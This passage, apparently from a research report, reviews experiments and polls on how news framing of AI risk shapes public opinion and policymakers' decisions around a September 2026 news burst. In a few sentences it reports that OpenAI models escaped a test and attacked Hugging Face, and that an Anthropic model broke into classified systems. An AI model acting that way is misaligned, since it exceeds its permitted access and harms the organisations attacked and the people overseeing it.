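In a separate condition, 97 people read three alarming articles about AI, including a passage that compared its potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, this time in favour of a change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so even the larger figure could reflect a modest shift. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers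 became more afraid of losing control of AI, the outcome closest to Coxon's warning.

This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of wordings, because Hou and colleagues only compared the 97 readers' answers before and after. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, which may explain some of the change in answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

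### Full articles and single sentences

An experiment published in Science Communication in 2025 found larger effects. In May 2024, 3,165 Americans from a commercial survey panel read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The outcomes were ratings on seven-point scales.

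| Outcome | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article may have had anywhere from a tiny to a moderate effect on support for regulation, the outcome that matters most for policy (the confidence interval is about 0.05 to 0.37). Its effect on general opinions of AI was much larger, so people can evidently become more negative about a technology without becoming much more supportive of regulating it.

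A flaw in the design probably affects these figures. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read and so lost nobody under this rule. It had 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the article groups. The people who remained in the article groups may already have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids the problem, since the same rule applied to both. Readers of the risks article supported AI development 0.91 points less than readers of the benefits article, a large difference for a two-minute read.

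An earlier study with much shorter texts found much smaller effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. One group read a single sentence with a "social progress" frame, which said AI could make people safer and improve lives. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

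Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who read the progress sentence and 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence. The difference was statistically significant but small (0.17 standard deviations). Neither group differed reliably from people who read no frame, who averaged 2.50. Pictures of Siri, household robots or the Terminator had no clear effect by themselves, but did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the progress sentence came with pictures of Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the Pandora's box sentence came with pictures of film villains.

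The length of the text may explain why the two experiments differ so much, as Bingaman and colleagues suggested. But the surveys were also four years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between.

### Demand for policy in three countries

Researchers would also like to know whether frames affect what people do, since giving an opinion about AI takes little effort. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Their preregistered experiment included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read either no statement or a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and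 promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The statements mostly weakened the views people already held. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic.

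Participants could also choose one of three petitions to support. In the group with no statement, 45 per cent were willing to sign one. Willingness fell by 3.0 percentage points after the optimistic statement and by 3.5 after the balanced one. It did not clearly change after the pessimistic statement, in which a politician warned about job losses, although that statement increased support for intervention. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but they found a reduction after only two of the three statements.

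Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition on Change.org, far fewer than had said they would. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment measured only how framing affected people's stated intention to sign.

### Message tests by interested groups

Campaigners run experiments to find out which message best serves an aim they have already chosen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to demand rules that would reduce AI risks, including existential ones. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans.

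Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. In its simplest form, the score for a message in such a test is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, they did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

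In a forced choice, some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people to act. No control group read a neutral text, and nobody checked whether participants later signed anything. The test therefore shows that people found these three extinction messages less compelling than the alternatives, but not that such messages mobilise no one. The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

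Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Eleven months later, Coxon's thread showed that a blunt extinction message can get attention. That does not refute their result, because people can view a message without being willing to sign anything.

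The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocacy groups on wording, wanted Americans to see AI as something people make, which can reproduce society's biases. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. The institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, years before publication. Participants had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing.

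Two messages about the people who choose AI's data and interpret its results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent compared with the control group. Another message, which likened AI to an amplifier of society's biases, reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4.0 per cent and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6 per cent. In each pair of results, one was significant at the usual 5 per cent level and the other only at the 10 per cent level.

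FrameWorks tested 32 messages. If it compared each with a control group on five outcomes, that would make 160 comparisons, and about eight would look significant by chance even if no message had any effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, but FrameWorks mentions no such correction, so its smaller effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### Why the most effective message may not be the most accurate

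A message test measures whether a text moves people in the direction its sponsor wants. It doesn't measure whether the text is accurate, which depends on the evidence about AI, or how important a danger is, which depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone can prevent it. The people who take such tests mostly don't know these things. The scores from October 2025 would be the same even if researchers later found that extinction was twice as likely as they had thought.

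Some messages work because they give a wrong impression. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. They note that vivid cases lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and conclude that stories of this kind are useful for raising the salience of AI "regardless of how common they may be". The deaths were real and the subject deserves attention, but a campaign that relies on people overestimating how often something happens misleads them, even if its stories are accurate. It could tell the same stories and add what researchers know about how common such cases are.

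The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI is not aware or conscious as people are. One reason it gives is that this calms existential fears. In focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. The institute admits that the definition leaves out technical detail and might make AI sound more objective than it is.

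A system's lack of consciousness does not mean that people can control it. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit that turns its framing research into advice for advocates, came out in August, a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Advocates can reasonably use the definition to explain biased data, but not to dismiss concerns about loss of control.

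The same caution applies to alarming texts. The 97 people who read articles about catastrophe viewed AI less favorably afterwards, and probably would have even if the articles had been wrong.

### From the laboratory to a week of news

The table gives the main result of each experiment.

| Experiment | People | What they read | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Five extinction headlines | Perceived likelihood of present harms +0.07 (scale 1–10) | −0.2 to +0.3 |
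| Hou and colleagues, wording | 718 in the US | Neutral articles with human-like or plainer wording | Evidence favours no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes | One outcome inconclusive |
| Hou and colleagues, alarming articles | 97 in the US | Three articles on catastrophic risks | Less favourable view of AI's effect on society | Very strong evidence of a change, but no control group |
| Mock news articles, 2025 | 3,165 in the US | About 400 words on risks or benefits | Support for AI development −0.67 or +0.24 (scale 1–7) | p = 0.001 and p = 0.002; uneven exclusions |
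| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 in the US | One sentence on progress or danger | Support for AI 0.18 points apart (scale 0–4) | p < 0.05; neither differs from no frame |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 in three countries | Pessimistic political statement | Demand for intervention +6.7 percentage points | About +4.3 to +9.1 |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 campaign messages | Jobs first, existential risk last | Ranking only; no control group |
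| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 in the US | Short messages on people's role in AI | Agreement that AI doesn't need humans −4.4% and −6.2% | One result significant only at 10% |

Most of these researchers made sure participants paid attention. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test. People scrolling through X face no such checks. Suppose a pessimistic statement raises demand for intervention by 6.7 points among people who read it properly, and one person in five does. The rise across the whole public would then be 0.2 × 6.7, or about 1.3 points, which most polls could not detect.

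On the other hand, participants usually read a text once, while people who followed the news in September 2026 saw the same warning many times. A week of news could therefore have a larger effect than the texts in these experiments did.

The best evidence on how long the effects last comes from Battiston and colleagues, who surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. They found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a difference between any two would be around 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed an effect half that size. The statement's effect had clearly shrunk, though it may not have disappeared. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government between the two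 surveys may also have changed what people wanted from politicians.

In a real debate, people also hear the other side. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed in 2004 that framing effects weaken when people read opposing frames together. In their experiments on government spending and an extremist group's rally, people who had read both sides tended to choose the policy that fitted their own values. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competition between frames changed framing effects but did not eliminate them, and that an argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated.

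The experiments on AI are too imprecise to show how far opposing frames cancel out. In Bingaman and colleagues' survey, people who read both sentences gave AI an average score of 2.55, which fell between the averages of the groups that read only one but was not reliably different from either. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. If its two halves had cancelled exactly, the increase would have been roughly 2 points, about halfway between the effects of the pessimistic statement (+6.7) and the optimistic one (−2.6). The result is consistent with exact cancelling, but also with people giving the pessimistic half more weight.

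The order of the messages also matters. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman presented opposing messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the earlier one's effect had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. If the AI debate works the same way, many people who read Coxon's thread on 8 September and Trump's "hoax" post six days later would have moved towards Trump's view, and a new incident in October could have moved them back.

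### What remains untested

None of these experiments tested a named insider's warning against the accusation that such warnings are a hoax, though this was the main conflict of September 2026. Their texts about AI's dangers were attributed to unnamed journalists, invented politicians or no one. When the president calls the fears a hoax, he may lead some of his supporters to reject a warning they would otherwise have accepted, and some of his opponents to accept one they would otherwise have rejected. A frame could then divide the public without changing the average opinion, and an experiment that reports only averages would miss the division.

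It is also unclear whether results from before July 2026 still hold. People who have since read about AI models breaking into companies may find a warning more believable. But they may also have firmer opinions, which would make any single article less persuasive.

An experiment that compared Coxon's post with Trump's would need a group that read both as well as one that read neither. It should also vary the order and the number of days between the posts, and question everyone again two months later. It would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, when about 64 per cent of people support intervention, each group needs roughly

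n = 16 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.03² ≈ 4,100 people

who are still answering at the end. With four groups that comes to more than 16,000 people, even before the researchers vary the order or the delay.

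## What polls can show about the effect of a burst of news

Nobody ran that experiment in September 2026, but several pollsters questioned Americans within three weeks of Coxon's thread. Americans had turned against AI before he resigned, and the best before-and-after comparison shows almost no change in how many expect it to harm their daily lives. It is harder to tell whether more people came to worry about extinction. More people probably came to see AI as an important issue, but they could have done so without changing their opinion of it.

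### Five polls

Yahoo News and YouGov had asked about extinction a year earlier, in a survey that SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes. In September 2026 Politico commissioned a poll from Public First, a London company unconnected to the US campaign group Public First Action. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report two of the other three polls. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the third, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

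| Poll | Date | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | US adults | Are you worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most were worried |
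| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |

Only the Quinnipiac question is in the pollster's exact words. The others are close paraphrases.

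### Likelihood, risk and concern

The figures 53, 63 and 73 could come from people who never changed their minds, even though they look like a steady rise. SmarterArticles treats the first two as a rise, writing that the September week "did move the numbers".

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent would probably say no if asked whether AI is likely to destroy humanity, because they think survival is far more likely. If asked how great the risk is, they might well call it moderate or significant, and they would certainly be concerned. They would be missing from the 53 per cent but included in both the 63 and the 73 per cent.

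Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because some people answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how bad it would be. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is also easy to agree with, since a person need only think a threat is possible.

Different questions sometimes give similar results. YouGov found in 2023 that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and in April that year that 46 per cent were concerned about this. But results can also differ widely, even when the same company asks the questions. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, by Blue Rose Research, a firm that advises Democrats, reports that 44 per cent of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 per cent pessimistic. When the firm asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, only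 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic. The published answers to the second question add up to 86 per cent, so some people presumably chose a middle option that the first question did not offer.

Headlines then changed the meaning again. Politico had asked people to judge a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported their answers as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported them as terror. The 63 per cent includes 26 per cent who called the risk only moderate, and a single poll cannot show the change implied by "now".

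### Why the margin of error is the smaller problem

A poll's margin of error shows how far its result might differ from the true figure because of who happened to be in the sample. For a simple random sample it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people. For Politico's 63 per cent, this gives

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 2,064) ≈ 0.021

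or about 2.1 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the result would fall within that distance of the truth. Politico's published margin of 2.2 points is the same calculation for an answer that half the sample chose, where the margin is widest.

The true margin is probably larger, because pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are under-represented in the sample, which makes the results less stable. A May 2026 survey by CBS News (2026) and YouGov also had 2,064 people, but CBS gave a margin of 2.7 points, presumably because it allowed for weighting. In a survey of 1,330 people by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), weighting raised the margin from 2.7 to 3.5 points.

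Even with that allowance, chance would explain a gap of only about 4 points between the Yahoo News and Politico results. The actual gap was 10 points, so most of it must come from something else, and the change of question is an obvious candidate.

Another problem is that most people don't answer polls. *Methodology* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Of the panel members Pew invited, 88 per cent took part. But after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or dropped out of it, the response rate was 3 per cent.

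Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people who answer surveys are worried about AI, compared with 50 per cent of people who don't. If 3 per cent of the public answers, then 50.3 per cent of the public is worried (0.03 × 60 + 0.97 × 50), but the poll would show about 60 per cent no matter how many people it included. Weighting by age or education would help only if those traits explained the difference.

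Another weakness of polls that let anyone sign up is that some people click through them carelessly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the example of one such poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov also uses volunteers, so a few of its respondents who said that AI would probably destroy humanity may not have read the question.

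Many of these errors are similar each time a pollster repeats a survey. If a poll always overstates worry by 10 points, the change from one month to another can still be accurate. Answers to a repeated question are therefore much better evidence about September than any single figure.

### Questions asked before and after 8 September

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The first two results come from the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published in March.

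| Release | More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The share expecting harm rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, when few people had heard of Jacob Coxon. It fell by 2 points over the next six months, which included the summer's hacking incidents and the September coverage. Quinnipiac's March sample had 1,397 people. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is around 5 points after weighting, so the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. The September coverage might have had a small effect on this opinion, but a large one is unlikely unless something else cancelled it out.

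The question asks about daily life, which is an important limit. Someone could read Coxon's thread, decide that AI might kill everyone within a decade, and still expect it to be useful at work in the meantime.

YouGov has asked a more relevant question, which is how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were somewhat or very concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43 per cent among 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). At the end of 2024, it was 36 per cent in a survey of 1,110 adults (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*).

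The April 2023 survey came days after the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause made headlines around the world. Concern later fell, as one would expect if the news had raised it temporarily. But nobody had asked the question just before the call, so concern may already have been just as high.

YouGov asked again in mid-September 2026. Its report *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* says that concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise among liberals is large, but it was measured over three years, and the thread appeared only in the last days of that period.

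Other polls suggest that the political gap opened before September, so Trump's "hoax" posts may have widened it but did not create it. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity, although that wording could also cover nuclear weapons. In June, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

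The best evidence for a short-term rise comes from two other YouGov articles. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same period and refers to that week's warnings. How much of either rise can be attributed to September depends on when the earlier survey was taken. A comparison with June would also include the effect of the July hacking incidents.

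Views on the pace of AI development had also hardened earlier. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) had already reported a Pew figure of 63 per cent in June, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reported that Fox News had found 59 per cent in January. AP-NORC's 64 per cent therefore needn't be a response to a month of alarming news. The wording differed, so these numbers don't form a trend either, but they do show that a majority held this view months before the thread.

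Pew repeated some of its questions from 12 to 18 October. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more people were worried than before that AI was moving too fast. Negative views of AI's effect on the environment and on schools rose sharply, mostly because of young adults. Coxon had mentioned neither subject. Disputes over data centres and students' use of chatbots are more plausible explanations, and both began well before September. Worry about jobs had been growing too. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

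Pew and AP-NORC both use standing panels, so they could question the same people again. If Pew compared its panel members' answers from June and October, it could see who had changed their minds and ask whether they had followed the September news. This would rule out the possibility that the results changed only because different people answered the second time, but it would not prove that the news was the cause.

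### How important people think AI is

People can believe that AI is extremely dangerous but rarely think about it. In a poll of 3,008 voters by The Argument, an online magazine, from 29 May to 3 June 2026, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Even if all of that 6 per cent thought extinction was likely, roughly three in four of the people who thought so still ranked at least two other issues higher.

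Blue Rose measures salience by forced choice. In this method, a pollster shows people a pair of issues, asks which matters more, and repeats the question with many different pairs. In its simplest form, an issue's score is

score = times chosen / times shown

and the pollster ranks the issues by score. The method prevents people from calling everything very important, as many do when they rate issues one at a time. In January 2026, Blue Rose ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. The firm reported another sharp rise in September.

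That is what agenda-setting would look like, and it fits the timing of the coverage better than anything in the opinion polls. But a forced-choice ranking is relative, so AI can also climb when people lose interest in something else. If many issues have similar scores, a small change in AI's score can move it up several places. The ranking also depends on which issues are listed. A voter who fears losing work to AI might choose "jobs" over "AI", and Blue Rose itself argues that Americans see AI and the cost of living as one threat.

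A later poll using the same scale would show whether the September rise lasted. Without one, the best guide is research on earlier bursts of coverage. When Gary King and his colleagues had small news outlets publish on random dates, the extra discussion on Twitter was gone by the sixth day. The September coverage was far larger and lasted longer, and a national election campaign followed it, so the public's interest may have faded more slowly.

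SmarterArticles argues that Americans' belief in extinction from AI has had little effect on their priorities. It cites a March 2026 Gallup survey that asked about 16 national worries, but AI was not on the list, so the survey cannot show how AI ranks among people's concerns. The article also mentions a London protest that drew about 300 people, but this took place in February, before the September warnings, so it cannot show how people responded to them.

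Polls may also be poor at predicting how much an issue will matter later. In a discussion of The Argument's results, one participant recalled that voters had opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, but that polls hadn't shown how badly the reversal would hurt Republicans until it happened. Another worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

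### Polls as campaign material

Pollsters choose the questions, and whoever publishes the results chooses which results to stress. Quinnipiac put the 73 per cent figure in the headline of its September release and reported further down that expectations of harm in daily life had hardly changed. Advocacy groups have more to gain from such choices than Quinnipiac does.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, criticised Blue Rose's report in March 2026. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the report "a Democratic Party messaging document" and makes four main complaints, some stronger than others.

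- **False choices.** Blue Rose asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, or give those companies incentives, even if jobs disappeared. People chose the workers by 58 to 20 per cent. ITIF rightly objects that a government could do both. But when it quoted the second option, it cut the part about America outcompeting the rest of the world, so the question looked more one-sided than it was.
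- **Loaded language.** ITIF objects that Blue Rose primed people by describing the economy as rigged for the elite. This is less convincing. The phrase was one of two answers to a question from December 2025, and the alternative was that things are mostly fair. Blue Rose asked its questions about AI in separate surveys the following January and March.
- **Selective results.** ITIF accuses the report of burying the even split between optimists and pessimists and leading with the 69 per cent who thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. In fact both figures are on the same slide, under a heading that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF leaves out a third result from that slide, the one in which pessimists outnumbered optimists by two to one.
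- **A false claim in an advertisement.** Blue Rose's report includes the script of an ad stating that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says that this figure has no credible basis, and Blue Rose gives no source for it. This is the most serious complaint, because the firm was measuring how well such videos increased support for Democrats.

The last complaint is about Blue Rose's advice to campaigns, and a misleading ad does not make the firm's other results wrong. Both organisations also have an interest in the outcome. Democrats gain if voters link AI to the cost of living, while technology companies gain if politicians believe the public is evenly divided.

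Groups that want stricter rules use polls too. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked people about government testing of new models. It told them that the tests would look for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, then presented arguments before asking for their opinion (AIPI, 2026). A question like this can show how people might respond to a debate, but many of them will have had no opinion on the subject until they read it. The Future of Life Institute also published a survey of 2,000 adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), while campaigning on the dangers of AI.

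Comparing several polls reduces reliance on any one pollster's choices. Roser, writing for the data publication Our World in Data, selected five surveys of randomly chosen Americans by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. The wording clearly affected the results. Only 9 per cent were positive about AI in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle answer, compared with 34 per cent in Quinnipiac's March poll, which did not. But in all five, more people were negative than positive. Biased wording could explain that result in one survey, but it is unlikely to explain it in five surveys that worded their questions differently.

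Four of the five surveys were complete before Coxon resigned. In the fifth, which Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October, 17 per cent of respondents called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good.

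## How coverage and framing affect policymakers

Voters may have barely changed their minds about AI in September 2026, but politicians follow the news more closely than most voters do and can act on it within days. Trump signed an accord with six AI companies fifteen days after calling fears of AI a hoax. In June, his administration had restricted two of Anthropic's models the day after Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that one of them had broken into classified systems. News coverage is only one of several possible causes of the accord, and officials gave a reason other than Warner's statement for the June order.

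### Four routes from the news to a decision

Coverage can influence a policymaker in at least four ways, and each should leave different traces.

| Route | Example | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | An official reads that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and decides that AI is more dangerous than she thought | Officials who never face voters change their minds too, and the change outlasts the coverage |
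| Beliefs about voters | A congressman sees a week of headlines and concludes that his constituents are worried | Politicians in close races respond most, and a poll works as well as a news story |
| Pressure to act | Reporters keep asking a minister what he will do, so he announces a review | Quick, visible and cheap measures, which lose momentum once reporters move on |
| Material for an existing position | A senator who already wants a pause quotes the story in a speech | New arguments and perhaps better timing, but the same policy |

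Bernie Sanders is an example of the last route, since he was already drafting his bill when Coxon resigned. Ted Cruz is harder to place. He may have called the risk "scary as hell" because he was persuaded, because he was thinking of voters, or just because he needed an answer for a reporter.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The closest experiment on AI tested whether legislators would look at a message, not whether they would agree with it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly varied the email's content and emphasis, which made six versions. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only some background on the think tank. The emphasis was either economic and technological competition or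 the ethics of AI. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Ethical messages also did as well as economic ones. Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

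These are relative increases. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged (an invented figure), the stories would have raised that to 67.

Opening an email is very weak evidence of a person's opinion, because staff open messages to sort them and some email software loads them automatically. Clicking a link or joining a webinar takes more interest, but a legislator who opposes AI rules might do either to learn the other side's arguments. Schiff and Schiff (2024) call the stories "persuasive" in their summary for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Their data don't establish this, because they did not ask legislators for their views on AI before or after the emails, or track how they voted.

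A story can hold legislators' attention and still reduce their support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories in favour of early childcare policies could reduce state legislators' support for those policies.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He randomly chose four of 16 bills to brief each legislator on, then compared support for each bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not. Legislators were more likely to support a bill if he had briefed them on it. But a private meeting with someone who works for a legislative caucus is very different from a news story, so the experiment doesn't show how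 a week of headlines would affect legislators.

Experiments on the general public may be a reasonable guide to how politicians would respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a review by Joshua Kertzer of 162 experimental results obtained from both the public and elites. In more than 98 per cent of cases the two groups did not differ in the direction of the effect, and in almost 90 per cent they did not differ in its size. But samples of politicians are usually small, so real differences can go undetected. The same paper reports an experiment with 117 British MPs on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, one of the few experiments on politicians and AI.

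### What officials thought before September 2026

Many officials were worried about AI well before Coxon resigned. After the email experiment, the same researchers invited the legislators to take a survey, and 129 of 7,355 responded. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 73 per cent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than easy to address. The parties disagreed more about the remedy. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The response rate was below 2 per cent, so the survey may have attracted legislators who already cared about AI.

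ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to far more news about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 516 local policymakers in 2022, before the release, and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, support for government oversight rose to a majority among Republicans. News coverage could explain this, but so could the officials' own experience of using chatbots.

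The most recent survey, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 national security specialists, 87 per cent of whom had worked or were working for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, with the middle half of estimates running from 15 to 75 per cent. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level.

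The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, supported the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample. But the survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, so neither that news nor Coxon's thread can explain the results.

*What Washington says about AGI*, an analysis from January 2026, found that few members of Congress had made public statements that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and that those who had were not concentrated in either party. Its author used language models to find and score the statements, and warns that the results are noisy.

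### A new frame and a weaker bill

Jacobson and her colleagues also examined how four AI bills became law. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters argued that the software could be racially biased, but opponents denied that the problem existed. The Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead, saying nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept public access to its documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

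In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires.

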